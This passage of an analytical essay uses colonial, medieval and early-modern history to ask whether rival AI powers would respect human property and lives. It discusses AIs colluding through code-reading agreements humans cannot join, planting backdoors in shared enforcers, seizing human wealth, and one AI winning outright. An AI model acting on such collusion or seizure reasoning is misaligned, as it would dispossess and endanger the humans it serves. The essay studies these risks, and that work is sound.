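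The dates do not quite support his claim. Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan in July 1894, shortly before Japan's war with China began, so victory cannot explain the first big concession. But Japan's military strength and its victories over China and Russia surely helped it to be treated as a great power. Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, considers the standard so vague that it served as window dressing for power politics, and thinks that Japan gained by understanding this sooner than China did. According to Suzuki, in *Civilization and Empire*, Japan saw a society of states that cooperated with its members and often coerced everyone else. Japan learned to treat outsiders the same way, and once it was a member, it claimed extraterritorial rights in China and annexed Korea.

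Humans shut out of a society of AI powers might hope to follow Japan's example. They might be able to meet part of an AI standard, such as having courts that reliably enforce contracts with AIs. But Japan had four decades, could buy the members' ships and hire their advisers, and was catching up with countries that changed fairly slowly. Humans would have to catch up with AI systems that might be improving much faster than humans were.

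### Kokotajlo's prophet

Daniel Kokotajlo used the colonial record in an online comment to argue against relying on a balance among AIs. In his first example, a tiger seizes a child and must be bewildered when the whole band of hunter-gatherers risk their lives to attack it, although the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers who plunder one farming village must be just as bewildered when thousands of farmers pay for an army to punish them. His last example was the peoples whom Europeans colonised, who saw nations that constantly fought one another divide up whole continents more or less peacefully.

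Kokotajlo next imagines a Native American "prophet" in the style of Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued that people should count on sharing law with AIs more than on sharing values. The prophet tells his people that the laws that keep the peace among Europeans will benefit them too. He says the balance of power among the Europeans will protect them once the Europeans recognise them as a nation and they have treaties and allies. Kokotajlo writes that this prophet would have been "disastrously wrong".

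He expects something similar if there are several AIs. He thinks they will find a way to cut humans out of whatever deal they reach, as European powers so often did with their native allies. He expects this even if the AIs have different designs, goals and owners, have been explicitly told to compete, or are fighting one another. He added, with much less confidence, that better-coordinated groups may fight less destructively among themselves. A beaten AI might surrender quickly and keep a smaller share of influence, with no property destroyed.

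The argument applies even if AIs with different goals remain rivals. Britain and France fought a long war over the Ohio country and ended it by agreeing on a border down the middle of the Mississippi, and the people who lived on either side had no part in the decision.

Native nations tried much of the prophet's plan. They signed hundreds of treaties with the United States. In 1923 the Cayuga leader Deskaheh went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to hear the case of the Six Nations (the Iroquois confederacy) against Canada. A few small member states supported him, but Britain opposed him, and the League never heard the case.

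The analogy is stronger on what happened than on why. Kokotajlo attributes the outcome to Europeans being better at coordinating, but a gap in coordination does not by itself determine who is left out. Tigers, for example, are left out of treaties without anyone having to exclude them. Europeans also treated native nations with more respect when those nations could seriously harm them, which suggests that strength mattered at least as much as coordination.

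Europeans brought a finished set of rules across the ocean and applied it to people who had never been part of it. AI systems, by contrast, are being developed under human law, in which humans have standing and AIs are property. Before AI powers could treat humans as outsiders, the rules about who counts as a member would have to change.

### What would draw the line

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect bargaining power to determine whose property AIs respect. They argue that two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, if humans could not put up much of a fight. Nor would an AI that took human property get a reputation among other AIs as a thief, just as a farmer who takes eggs from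 a hen does not lead people to think he will steal from his neighbours.

If that is right, humans cannot infer from good behaviour among AI powers how those powers will treat them. The comparison with hens assumes, however, that the AIs already see humans as outsiders. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI training company Mechanize, asks in *The case for AI property rights* why the world should split into AIs on one side and humans on the other, when it could split into several coalitions that each contain both. He points out that most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, though he thinks the division between humans and AIs would become more natural if humans denied AIs all rights. A reader of a forum essay on the same subject expected the AIs themselves to divide, with those that partly share human goals rallying around humanity and the rest forming a rival bloc.

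The division between AIs and humans would be much less arbitrary if AIs could make a kind of agreement that humans could not join. Writers on AI have proposed several such kinds of agreement.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners each face two years in prison. Informing on the other takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to the other's, so each is better off informing whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and each serves three years instead of two.

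The problem changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2014, researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described a program called FairBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. By definition, a proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. When each FairBot finds it, they cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

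Humans cannot take part in agreements that depend on the parties reading each other's code, because they can neither show an AI their own code nor make sense of the AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone shopping for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, the car is worth buying only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A dealer who sees that the customer knows nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. Similarly, an AI might keep its word only to partners who can tell whether it is the kind of system that does.

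**Building a successor together.** Two AIs could jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust, and hand power to it in small steps. The forum essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a successor whose values are a weighted sum of its makers' values. Suppose the two AIs settle on weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they gave humans a weight of 0.1, their own would fall to 0.54 and 0.36, and they would get nothing they needed in return. Humans could not insist on a share, because in this scenario they have not learned how to specify their own values or check whether a program has them.

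**Merging.** AIs might also combine their minds or goals directly to avoid losses from competing. This would end the balance of power by leaving a single power.

The essay also makes a more modest argument that needs none of this technology. It imagines a tribe visited by two colonising nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers the offer, which is a good one. But it meets its enemy much more often than it meets the tribe, and in those meetings it trades hints about the plan for small advantages. Soon the enemy knows about the plan and can make a better offer, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense. The bargain gradually shifts in the nations' favour because they negotiate with each other more often and understand each other faster.

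### How well could AIs agree?

Assadi replies that the two obstacles Goldstein found between humans and AIs, private information and unenforceable promises, would also exist between AIs. An AI may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing what makes it strong. Sharing code would not remove these problems, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than formally verifiable software. If two AIs built an enforcer together, one might plant a hidden flaw or back door in it, and the weaker builder might not be skilled enough to find it.

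These objections count heavily against the perfect version of the theory. FairBot depends on both players knowing that they have each other's exact code, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves do not imagine that real AIs would run on proofs. An AI that received a copy of its rival's network would also have to check that the rival was running that network and had no other copies with different instructions.

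Daniel Filan argued in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, that it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already found every major way of coordinating. A future method might be as far beyond humans as language is beyond other animals. Assadi agreed that humans are unlikely to have reached the limit. He doubted that merging would be useful, but saw value in simulating a business partner in a thousand situations to find out whether the partner would commit fraud. AIs might do this with humans too, by training a model on a person's data, so the method need not exclude humans.

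Assadi shows that several AIs would probably not act as one. This defeats the claim that a balance among them is impossible, but Kokotajlo's argument requires much less unity than that. The European powers had plenty of private information and often broke their promises to one another, yet they used ordinary treaties to divide most of Africa in about thirty years without a major war among themselves. Obstacles to agreement among AIs would help humans mainly by making deals slower and less stable, leaving periods when an AI power might want human help.

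### How complete was conquest?

Peoples outside the society of states did not always lose everything when they were conquered. Assadi argues that people who worry about AI exaggerate how often conquerors took everything or exterminated the conquered. His examples, mostly from his conversation with Filan, are the Aztec royal family, who became Spanish nobles; the city of Tlaxcala in Mexico, which kept some of its lands; and Indian princes, who held their titles throughout British rule. The ruler of Hyderabad lost his state only in 1948, after the British had left.

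Filan was not persuaded. He thought conquest had led to enslavement fairly often, and mentioned the Romans. Assadi answered that even the Romans did not usually enslave everybody or take most of the land. Filan pointed out that a conqueror can take a great deal without taking everything, and that this is sometimes in the conqueror's interest. Assadi agreed. He thought Thomas Jefferson's plan to turn Native Americans into farmers and acquire most of their land had been economically rational, though not necessarily just.

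The Mexican and Indian examples are broadly correct, but they describe allies and elites. Tlaxcala fought alongside Hernán Cortés, and the crown rewarded it with considerable self-government and a promise never to grant it to a private lord. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) traces how settlers and demands for labour eroded those privileges. Meanwhile, by common estimates, the native population of central Mexico fell by 80% or more within a century, mostly from epidemics that forced labour and hunger made worse. In India, the British kept annexing princely states until the rebellion of 1857 convinced them that loyal princes were more useful if left in power.

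Assadi's own exception is Tasmania, which he considers the most plausible case of total expropriation that paid. On his account, the Tasmanians had so little technology and political organisation that there was nobody for the British to negotiate with. Colonists killed many of them, and the government sent the survivors to an island where most of them died. (He calls it Baffin Island in the interview; it was Flinders Island, in Bass Strait.)

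The historian Henry Reynolds gives a very different account of the negotiations in *Fate of a Free People* (1995). He argues that the Tasmanians fought an effective guerrilla war and stopped because they believed they had made an agreement with the colonial government. In 1846 the exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner and had kept their part of the agreement. If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians were able to negotiate but had no one who would hold the British to the result. Several thousand Tasmanians today trace their descent from the Aboriginal Tasmanians of that time, many through women who lived with seal hunters on the islands.

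Conquerors generally left people in place when they wanted their taxes, labour or help in governing, as in Mexico and India. They took nearly everything when they wanted land without its inhabitants, as sheep farmers did in Tasmania. This pattern supports Assadi's view that total expropriation was uncommon, but it gives little reassurance to humans if AI powers do not need their work. Assadi relies instead on timing, because he expects AIs to become part of human property law long before the gap in ability grows as wide as it was in Tasmania. He accepts that expropriation becomes more likely if a sharply separate and very powerful society of AIs appears suddenly.

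### Predictions for the three situations

If humans were outsiders, rivalry among AI powers would protect them only until the powers settled who could claim what. Until then, an AI power might pay for human help, as Britain and France paid native nations for theirs, and some human communities could keep their possessions and govern themselves. Once the other powers accepted an AI power's claim to a region or a network, they would stop questioning what it did to the people there. Humans would probably survive this period in most places, but they could lose anything an AI power found useful.

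A settlement among the AI powers would be the most dangerous moment for humans. The powers would divide human possessions among themselves, perhaps with a promise to look after the humans who came with them, and each would let the others interpret that promise as they liked. Humans might go on using their homes and farms for years, until the power that held the territory wanted the land or the electricity. They would govern themselves only as long as that power did not want to govern them. Their survival would depend on its needs and goodwill, because the other powers would regard their treatment as an internal matter.

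If one AI power then defeated the rest, humans would lose any remaining chance of finding another ally or buyer for what they owned. Little would change for those the settlement had already assigned to the winner.

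## Humans as subjects protected by a law the AI powers share

The rules that Europeans kept among themselves did little for non-Europeans. Humans may start from a better position with AI, because courts and land registries already protect human property and would be in place before AI systems began to trade on their own account. If the AI powers kept the existing law because they needed secure property among themselves, it might cover humans too, even those who no longer produced anything an AI wanted to buy.

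Robin Hanson, whose views Kokotajlo's prophet echoed, made this argument in 2009. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft in check, and would care little how the locals answered surveys about their values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would worry less about demand for their skills and mostly about whether the locals respected property. Hanson compared humans among far more capable robots to those retirees. If the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, he thought, the humans' "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

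The argument that a shared law would protect humans depends on the AI powers being unable to remove that protection from humans while keeping it for themselves. A retiree living abroad is safe partly because the courts that protect her flat also protect her neighbours' flats. If the neighbours could remove her protection and keep their own, she would need some other reason to feel secure.

### Lawyers and their clients

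D'Angelo used the comparison with lawyers to argue that people who deal mainly with one another can still serve outsiders. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and meet each other far more often than they meet any one client. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, they should form a coalition against the public, yet the legal system mostly works.

Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together "cannot casually exterminate nonlawyers". D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could, because doing so would leave them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that many lawyers wouldn't want to, but said building even one AI like that is the alignment problem.

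Opposing lawyers have several reasons not to sell out their clients. Clients pay them and can dismiss them, and judges and professional bodies punish collusion. These pressures depend on people outside the profession having money, votes or force, so they would weaken as humans lost power to AIs. But lawyers also live under the law they practise, and one who helped to destroy property law would put her own house at risk. The same self-interest might restrain AIs with no affection for humans, provided that they could not remove the law's protection from humans alone.

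### Why a majority might hold together

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, at first doubted Hanson's claim. She had assumed that law would protect humans only while AIs were about as weak as humans. After that, it seemed, an AI should take a person's property as soon as it was worth more than the cost of seizing it plus anything the person would produce with it. But Grace noticed that this reasoning is about one powerful AI facing one person. When there are many AIs and many people, an AI also has to consider what the other AIs will do.

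Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everybody. Grace describes law as a way out of this. A very large group commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so whoever attacks a weak party has to face the whole group. The victim's strength then hardly matters. Humans could be powerless and still be safe, as long as it was hard to organise a majority of the powerful against the law.

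Grace gives two reasons why it would be hard for a majority to rob a minority, and neither requires the AIs to be kind. First, conspirators have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, and each new recruit makes a report more likely. Second, once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects recruiting for the next robbery to be easier. Those who might be in the next minority therefore have a reason to refuse to join the first robbery, which makes a majority harder to assemble.

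Compassion and conformity may also help keep human law stable, and AIs might lack both. To see how much they matter, Grace considered people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought these people were usually treated much better than they would be without law, but she had not looked into it closely. Even if she is right, such people often have relatives and sympathisers to defend them, so we cannot tell from their treatment how much law alone protects them.

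The number of AI powers matters too. Grace pointed out that three agents with half the world's power would find it easier to organise a takeover than millions of people would. In the coalition model, three AIs could expel the humans and still form a lasting group, so none of them would have to fear being expelled next. Her argument works best with many AIs of different strengths and shifting alliances. Kokotajlo's "basically 10 minds" would be much less favourable to it.

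### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

Assadi's case for giving AIs property rights, last revised in January 2026, centres on precedent. He puts Alaska's wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

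His evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In his conversation with Filan he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot account for the whole collapse. In addition, the Bolsheviks took from people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Taking from humans who lived on rents and dividends would not disrupt production in this way, and could damage the economy only by making AIs fear for their own property.

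Assadi does not think this fear depends on human values. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers, who expected a successful hunter to share his kill and punished refusal with ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. Assadi therefore argues that respect for large private fortunes is a solution to a problem that any complex economy has, rather than a human instinct. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy them, and would have to weigh that option against the risks of a revolution. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also favour rights for AIs, but they assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, while Assadi's argument is meant to hold even if AIs don't.

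For this to work, the AIs would need property of their own to protect. Assadi would give rights to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations, which he did not think was true of the systems of the time. To recover the cost of building an AI with rights, a company would have to train it to hand over some of its wages willingly. He counts this as an advantage because it would reward companies for solving the alignment problem. Filan objected that property rights hardly seem necessary if a company can train an AI to give its money away. Assadi replied that the values of AIs would probably drift over many generations, and that humans would then need the law.

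### How much fear would be enough?

Neither Grace nor Assadi works out how afraid the AIs would have to be. The following calculation is not theirs, and it is deliberately simple. Suppose that *N* equally strong AIs own everything except a share *s*, which belongs to humans. Each AI then holds (1 − *s*)/*N*. If they seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each holds 1/*N*. But the seizure sets a precedent, which adds a probability *p* that any one AI will later lose everything. Each can now expect (1 − *p*)/*N*. If we ignore the cost of fighting and any lost output, taking pays only if

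(1 − *p*)/*N* > (1 − *s*)/*N*, which is the same as *p* < *s*.

The number of AIs cancels out, so the result depends on whether the added risk is larger or smaller than the humans' share.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Each AI's share before | Each AI's share after | Added risk that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 10% | Above 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | Above 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Above 50% |

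An AI's fear that its own property would be seized next protects modest human holdings much better than large ones. If humans own 1% of everything, a fairly slight fear is enough to protect them, but if they own half, each AI would have to think that the seizure made its own ruin more likely than not. In a rich enough world, modest holdings might be plenty. A participant in one online debate imagined humans owning 0.01% of the universe, with each person many orders of magnitude richer than today. At that share, an added risk of ruin above one in ten thousand would be enough to deter an AI from joining the seizure.

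Lost output makes the protection stronger. If the seizure frightened AIs into producing a tenth less, each could expect only 0.9(1 − *p*)/*N* afterwards. Humans with less than a tenth of all wealth would then be safe even if no AI expected to be robbed. Humans with half of all wealth would be safe only if *p* were above about 44%.

The sum also implies that the danger to humans would change over time. Humans own nearly everything today, but Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property because they will earn more and invest it. The dangerous period would come when AIs were already strong enough to seize human property and humans still owned a large part of the world. If humans got through that period, they would become safer as their share of the world's property shrank.

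AIs could also take only part of what humans own. If humans paid a 2% annual land tax by giving up land, they would have about 36% of their original land after fifty years, even with the law meant to protect it still in force. AIs already used to paying taxes might not see the tax as a threat.

### Would the AIs expect to be next?

Filan's main objection is that the AIs would have an obvious place to stop robbing others. If humans produce nothing and every AI produces something, the AIs can rob only those who produce nothing, so an AI that is still working would have no reason to worry about being robbed.

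Assadi answered with three imaginary classes of AI: weak A systems, middling B systems and very capable C systems. The A systems might be useful for now, but one day they would be obsolete and still own their savings, which would put them in the same position as the humans. A rule that allowed the useless to be robbed would therefore be bad for them, as it would for anyone who expects to become useless. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire, though he did not want to rely on that.

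This is a good answer as long as AIs expect newer AIs to replace them. But an AI might keep its goals and savings and upgrade its abilities. It would then never become useless, so Filan's line would look safe to it. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because designers could build them for it, whereas the brain did not evolve to be upgraded.

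Filan also imagined an economy in which the best AIs do 60% of the work and expect never to be obsolete, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. The best AIs would then have no reason to fear a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would fear it, and that they might strike or at least demand higher wages if the best AIs robbed the humans. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. He added that an economy would always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the best AIs would have to build them again.

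The strike is the more promising part of this defence, because it relies on fear among the weaker AIs rather than the strongest. But the weaker AIs would strike to protect themselves. If the strongest AIs could convince them that they were safe, perhaps through one of the agreements that humans cannot join, the weaker AIs would have no reason to strike on humans' behalf.

Even if nearly every AI respected human property, one might seize some of it. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of doing so, and worried that one seizure would make the next more likely. If a hundred AIs decided independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Assadi suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

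The Cherokee case shows how policing can fail. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. President Andrew Jackson's government pressed for their removal anyway, and in 1838 the army drove most of them west. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States and the wars with them cost more. If he is right, the precedent harmed the United States, but that did not save the Cherokees. Later governments and soldiers in the West bore most of the harm, while settlers got the land at once.

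### Hens, pigs and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a farmer who takes a hen's eggs without alarming his neighbours is a more basic challenge to Assadi. If AIs could rob humans without alarming one another, *p* in the calculation would be zero, and even a very small human share would be worth taking.

Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because they can't explain an offer to them. In an example he takes from Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could tell them what to do and what they would get for it. Humans can understand a contract, so AIs could include them in the law at the level they understand. A man who sells ice cream on a beach could not follow Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon does not seize his ice cream. Assadi's important qualification is that the seller and Amazon began in the same system of property, whereas a hen never owned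 her eggs.

Filan raised the pig as a harder case, since it has some grasp of not wanting to be killed. People would have a reason to spare pigs if they feared that stronger beings would one day copy their example, yet most people eat them. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, so the pig is not keeping its side of any rule. He also said that most people have never considered how a future AI might judge them, whereas every AI would know that more capable AIs were coming. He wondered whether he should become a vegetarian again.

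Filan observed that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, although they are more often vegetarian than the general population. These people have considered the possibility of more powerful successors, but they may doubt that what they eat would influence an AI. An AI could have the same doubt about its own successors, and the fear of setting an example would then have little effect on it.

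In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city that nominally belongs to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the law reserves most of the city's property for their benefit. Nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. They expect AIs to feel about a world in which slow and stupid primates own almost everything as humans would feel about the mice's city.

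Some of the disagreement over whether a law shared by AI powers would protect humans comes from different assumptions about how much humans would own. If humans owned nearly everything and could not defend it, they would probably be in a poor position, but if they owned little, they might be fairly safe under the same law. The stronger objection is that owning little does not protect a hen, since the farmer takes her eggs anyway. Whether humans would be safer than the hen depends on whether AIs would see them as lesser owners or as things that cannot own anything.

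### Which subjects did the powerful protect?

Medieval barons had armies, distrusted one another, and wanted a law that would keep both their rivals and the king off their land. In June 1215 a group of them forced King John of England to agree to Magna Carta. Clause 39, in The Magna Carta Project's translation, forbade the king to arrest, dispossess or otherwise ruin a free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or by "the law of the land".

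Among free men, this worked much as Grace and Assadi would predict. The magnates were most interested in clause 39 because their disputes with the king were often about land, but they did not limit its protection to themselves. In 1206 a minor Yorkshire landowner, Alan of Beadlum, offered the king a riding horse to promise that he would not lose his land without a judgment of the royal court. Clause 39 later promised the same protection to every free man without payment.

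Magna Carta did little to protect the unfree peasants, known as villeins. Carpenter (2015), in *What did Magna Carta mean to the English in 1215?*, estimates that the unfree made up perhaps half of England's population of about 3 million. Their lords could still dispossess them at will, and the law barred them from the king's courts in any matter concerning their land or services. One chapter protected villeins from excessive fines imposed by the king, but not from those imposed by their lords. This protection also benefited the lords, since a villein ruined by the king's fines could not pay his rent.

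The barons also worried about precedent, which did not always help the people below them. When London joined their revolt, the city expected that the king would need the kingdom's consent to levy tallage, an arbitrary tax on towns. The barons dropped this demand at Runnymede. Carpenter explains that many of them had towns of their own, and that limiting the king's right to levy tallage might have put their own right in doubt. AI powers could likewise hesitate to support a strong general property law that might one day stop them from taking something they wanted.

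The nobles of Poland-Lithuania went much further in securing their own liberty. In 1430 the king promised not to imprison a landed noble without a court judgment, and from 1573 the nobles elected their kings. A noble with one small farm was legally equal to a magnate with hundreds of villages. As in England, the weak shared the protection of the strong if they belonged to the class the law covered.

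The peasants had once been better protected. The fourteenth-century statutes of Casimir the Great let an entire village leave its lord if, for instance, he raped a peasant's wife or daughter, and let relatives inherit from a peasant who died childless. From 1496 a peasant needed the lord's permission even for a short absence, according to *Legal Issues Related to the Flight of Peasants in Old Poland* (Konarski, 2019). In 1518 the king stopped hearing complaints from peasants on private estates against their lords. The nobles used the Sejm to make runaways easier to recover, and their local assemblies called for shorter trials and no right of appeal. On some estates leaseholders and their servants beat peasants so badly that the peasants died or lost their health.

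Money had a lot to do with it. Culture.pl's *What is Serfdom?* explains that as farming in western Europe improved, Polish nobles could keep up their income from grain only by working their serfs harder or colonising more land. By the early seventeenth century, verses describing the country as a hell for peasants were circulating, and Bogucka (1993) found that nobles willingly copied them into their household books. Some nobles seem to have felt guilty about their serfs, but this did not lead them to change the law.

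Poland is a difficult case for Assadi because its peasants began with some legal protection and lost it, while the nobles' own rights did not suffer. A noble who took away a peasant's right to leave had no reason to think another noble would do the same to him, because his status came from birth and he could expect his children to have it too. The law did not divide people by usefulness, since the nobles lived on the peasants' work. If AIs drew a similar legal line between themselves and humans, an AI could become obsolete and still be protected.

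The dissolution of the English monasteries between 1536 and 1540 comes closer to the seizure that Assadi has in mind. The monasteries held perhaps a quarter of the country's land, by some estimates, under the same law as other landowners, and they had few soldiers to defend it. Henry VIII took the land with Parliament's consent, paid many of the monks pensions, and sold much of it to nobles and gentry. The precedent spread mainly to similar bodies. In 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. Lay landowners did not conclude that their own estates were next, and many bought monastic land. Property law remained in force, and the monks survived without most of what their houses had owned.

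### Where AIs would draw the line

Assadi recognises that AIs could settle on a different rule from the present one. They might respect property only for a single superintelligence, only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, or for all AIs but not humans. He argues against the last rule by adding to his point about mixed coalitions that current AIs do not have an especially alien culture. Denying AIs rights could still unite them, and he notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

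Grace had come to a similar conclusion about the boundary between humans and AIs. If a group is sharply defined, the majority can rob it, treat the robbery as a special case, and expect no one else to be robbed. She therefore thought humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship between humans and robots. On this view, separate laws for humans and AIs would be a serious mistake, because they would mark exactly where protection could end.

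Mixing humans and AIs together, as in a company with shareholders of both kinds, would protect the humans only if it made AIs unsure whether a rule aimed at humans would also hurt them. Seizing the humans' shares would alarm the AI shareholders if they thought their own could be next. But an AI could use the share register to tell the two groups apart, and if it could confiscate the humans' shares under a rule that left every AI shareholder unaffected, the mixed ownership would offer little protection.

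### Predictions for rivalry, settlement and victory

If many AI powers competed peacefully and none could be sure of staying near the top, a shared law would probably protect human survival and modest possessions. It would give less protection to large estates, which AIs might seize or slowly tax away, and very little to human self-government. AIs might enforce a human's title to a house without giving humans a vote on housing law, and Hanson's retirees did not need a vote for the law to protect them. Open war between the AIs would make even the house less secure, since each power would urgently need whatever it could seize.

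If the AI powers reached a settlement that upheld one law for all owners, humans would be safer than before, because every power would have a stake in punishing theft from anyone. This is the best outcome that a settlement offers in any of the analogies so far. But if the powers guaranteed only one another's property, they would no longer need a law that protected every owner. Humans would then be like the Polish peasants, whose lords had a secure law among themselves and wrote the peasants' obligations into it.

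Assadi accepts that the protection would end if one AI defeated the others. A winner that could do everything for itself would have no trading partners to frighten and no economy to preserve. He thinks such a victory would most likely come from AI rapidly improving its own software. That improvement would speed up if software efficiency doubled more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and fade if it doubled less than once. Assadi thought recent progress was about as likely as not to have been above that threshold. He put the chance of an actual software explosion at only 5–10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it lasted and AIs would have to generate all their own data.

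Filan asked Assadi how likely human extinction or enslavement would be if AIs had property rights. Assadi guessed 5–10%, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He thought most of the remaining risk came from one AI, or one tightly coordinated society of AIs, overtaking the rest of the economy very quickly. In that case, humans would keep only what the winner chose to leave them, regardless of their earlier legal rights.

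## Humans as subjects whom rival rulers need

A property law shared by the AI powers might protect people who produced nothing, but rulers have more often protected their subjects because they needed them. A king preparing for war needed grain, money and soldiers, and he could not get them for long from people he had ruined. If his neighbours were arming too, he needed more of all three, and his subjects could sometimes ask for something in return. Rivalry between rulers can therefore improve their subjects' position, but only while the rulers cannot get what they need elsewhere.

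### War, taxes and bargaining

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of this process in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). He had earlier counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Those that survived had to prepare for war, which took men, weapons, food and above all money. Rulers had to get these from people who had other uses for them and who hid their goods, fled, rioted or rebelled. Crushing every revolt was slow and expensive, so rulers also bargained. They confirmed old privileges, called assemblies to approve taxes and set up courts to hear complaints.

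Ordinary people gained most when rulers wanted them as soldiers. Before the French Revolution, many European armies relied heavily on foreign mercenaries, whom a ruler could hire with borrowed money. From the 1790s, states increasingly conscripted their own populations. In Tilly's account, this forced states to concede more to those populations, eventually including wider voting rights and social benefits.

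Being useful to a ruler may keep people alive, but it wins them rights only if they can withhold what the ruler wants. The terms they got depended on how easily the ruler could take it by force. In the Dutch Republic, rulers relied on merchants who could move their money elsewhere. Russia had much less trade to tax, and its rulers took men and grain by force with the landlords' help. In 1653 the Elector of Brandenburg confirmed his nobles' power over their peasants in return for money for an army. The peasants' work helped pay for that army, but the Elector bargained with the nobles who controlled them. King Leopold's agents in the Congo also needed workers, and they took hostages to get them.

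Subjects could withhold what a ruler needed from them by leaving. In 1685 Louis XIV ended the toleration of Protestants in France, and within weeks Brandenburg was offering them tax exemptions and church services in French. About 20,000 of them settled there. Their skills would have been worth much less to them if no other ruler had wanted those skills.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested part of this account in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), a study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000. Many countries had long taxed inheritances, but before the twentieth century few taxed them heavily enough to reduce large fortunes. Scheve and Stasavage examined whether heavier taxes came because poorer people had won the vote or because governments had drafted them for mass warfare.

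For each country, they recorded the top inheritance tax rate for direct descendants. They counted a country as mobilised if it was fighting another state and had at least 2% of its population in the armed forces. They then compared the change in tax rates in mobilised countries with the change over the same years in the others. If, hypothetically, the top rate rose by 25 points in mobilised countries and by 5 in the others, this method would attribute 20 points to mobilisation. It removes the effects of lasting differences between countries and of trends they all shared.

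Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised the top rate of inheritance tax, and little evidence that wider suffrage did. In Britain, a typical case, the top rate rose from 15% in 1913 to 40% in 1919. Taxes on high incomes rose even more steeply in some of the countries that fought. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% before the First World War to 77% in 1918.

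The comparison can show that mobilisation and taxes rose together, but it is weaker evidence that one caused the other. A causal reading assumes that tax rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the wars, which nobody can check. The world wars also brought huge debts, stronger labour movements and, after 1917, a fear of revolution. Most of the mobilisation in the data comes from those two wars, so the countries are hardly independent tests. Higher taxes on the rich also don't show that the poor gained rights, since a government may simply want the money.

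It is also unclear why mobilisation would have had this effect. Scheve and Stasavage emphasise fairness: many people thought that a state that conscripted the poor should also conscript the wealth of the rich. In Tilly's account, subjects won concessions because they could make trouble. The tax data fit both explanations, but the difference matters for AI because an AI power might make concessions in return for human cooperation while being indifferent to an argument about equal sacrifice.

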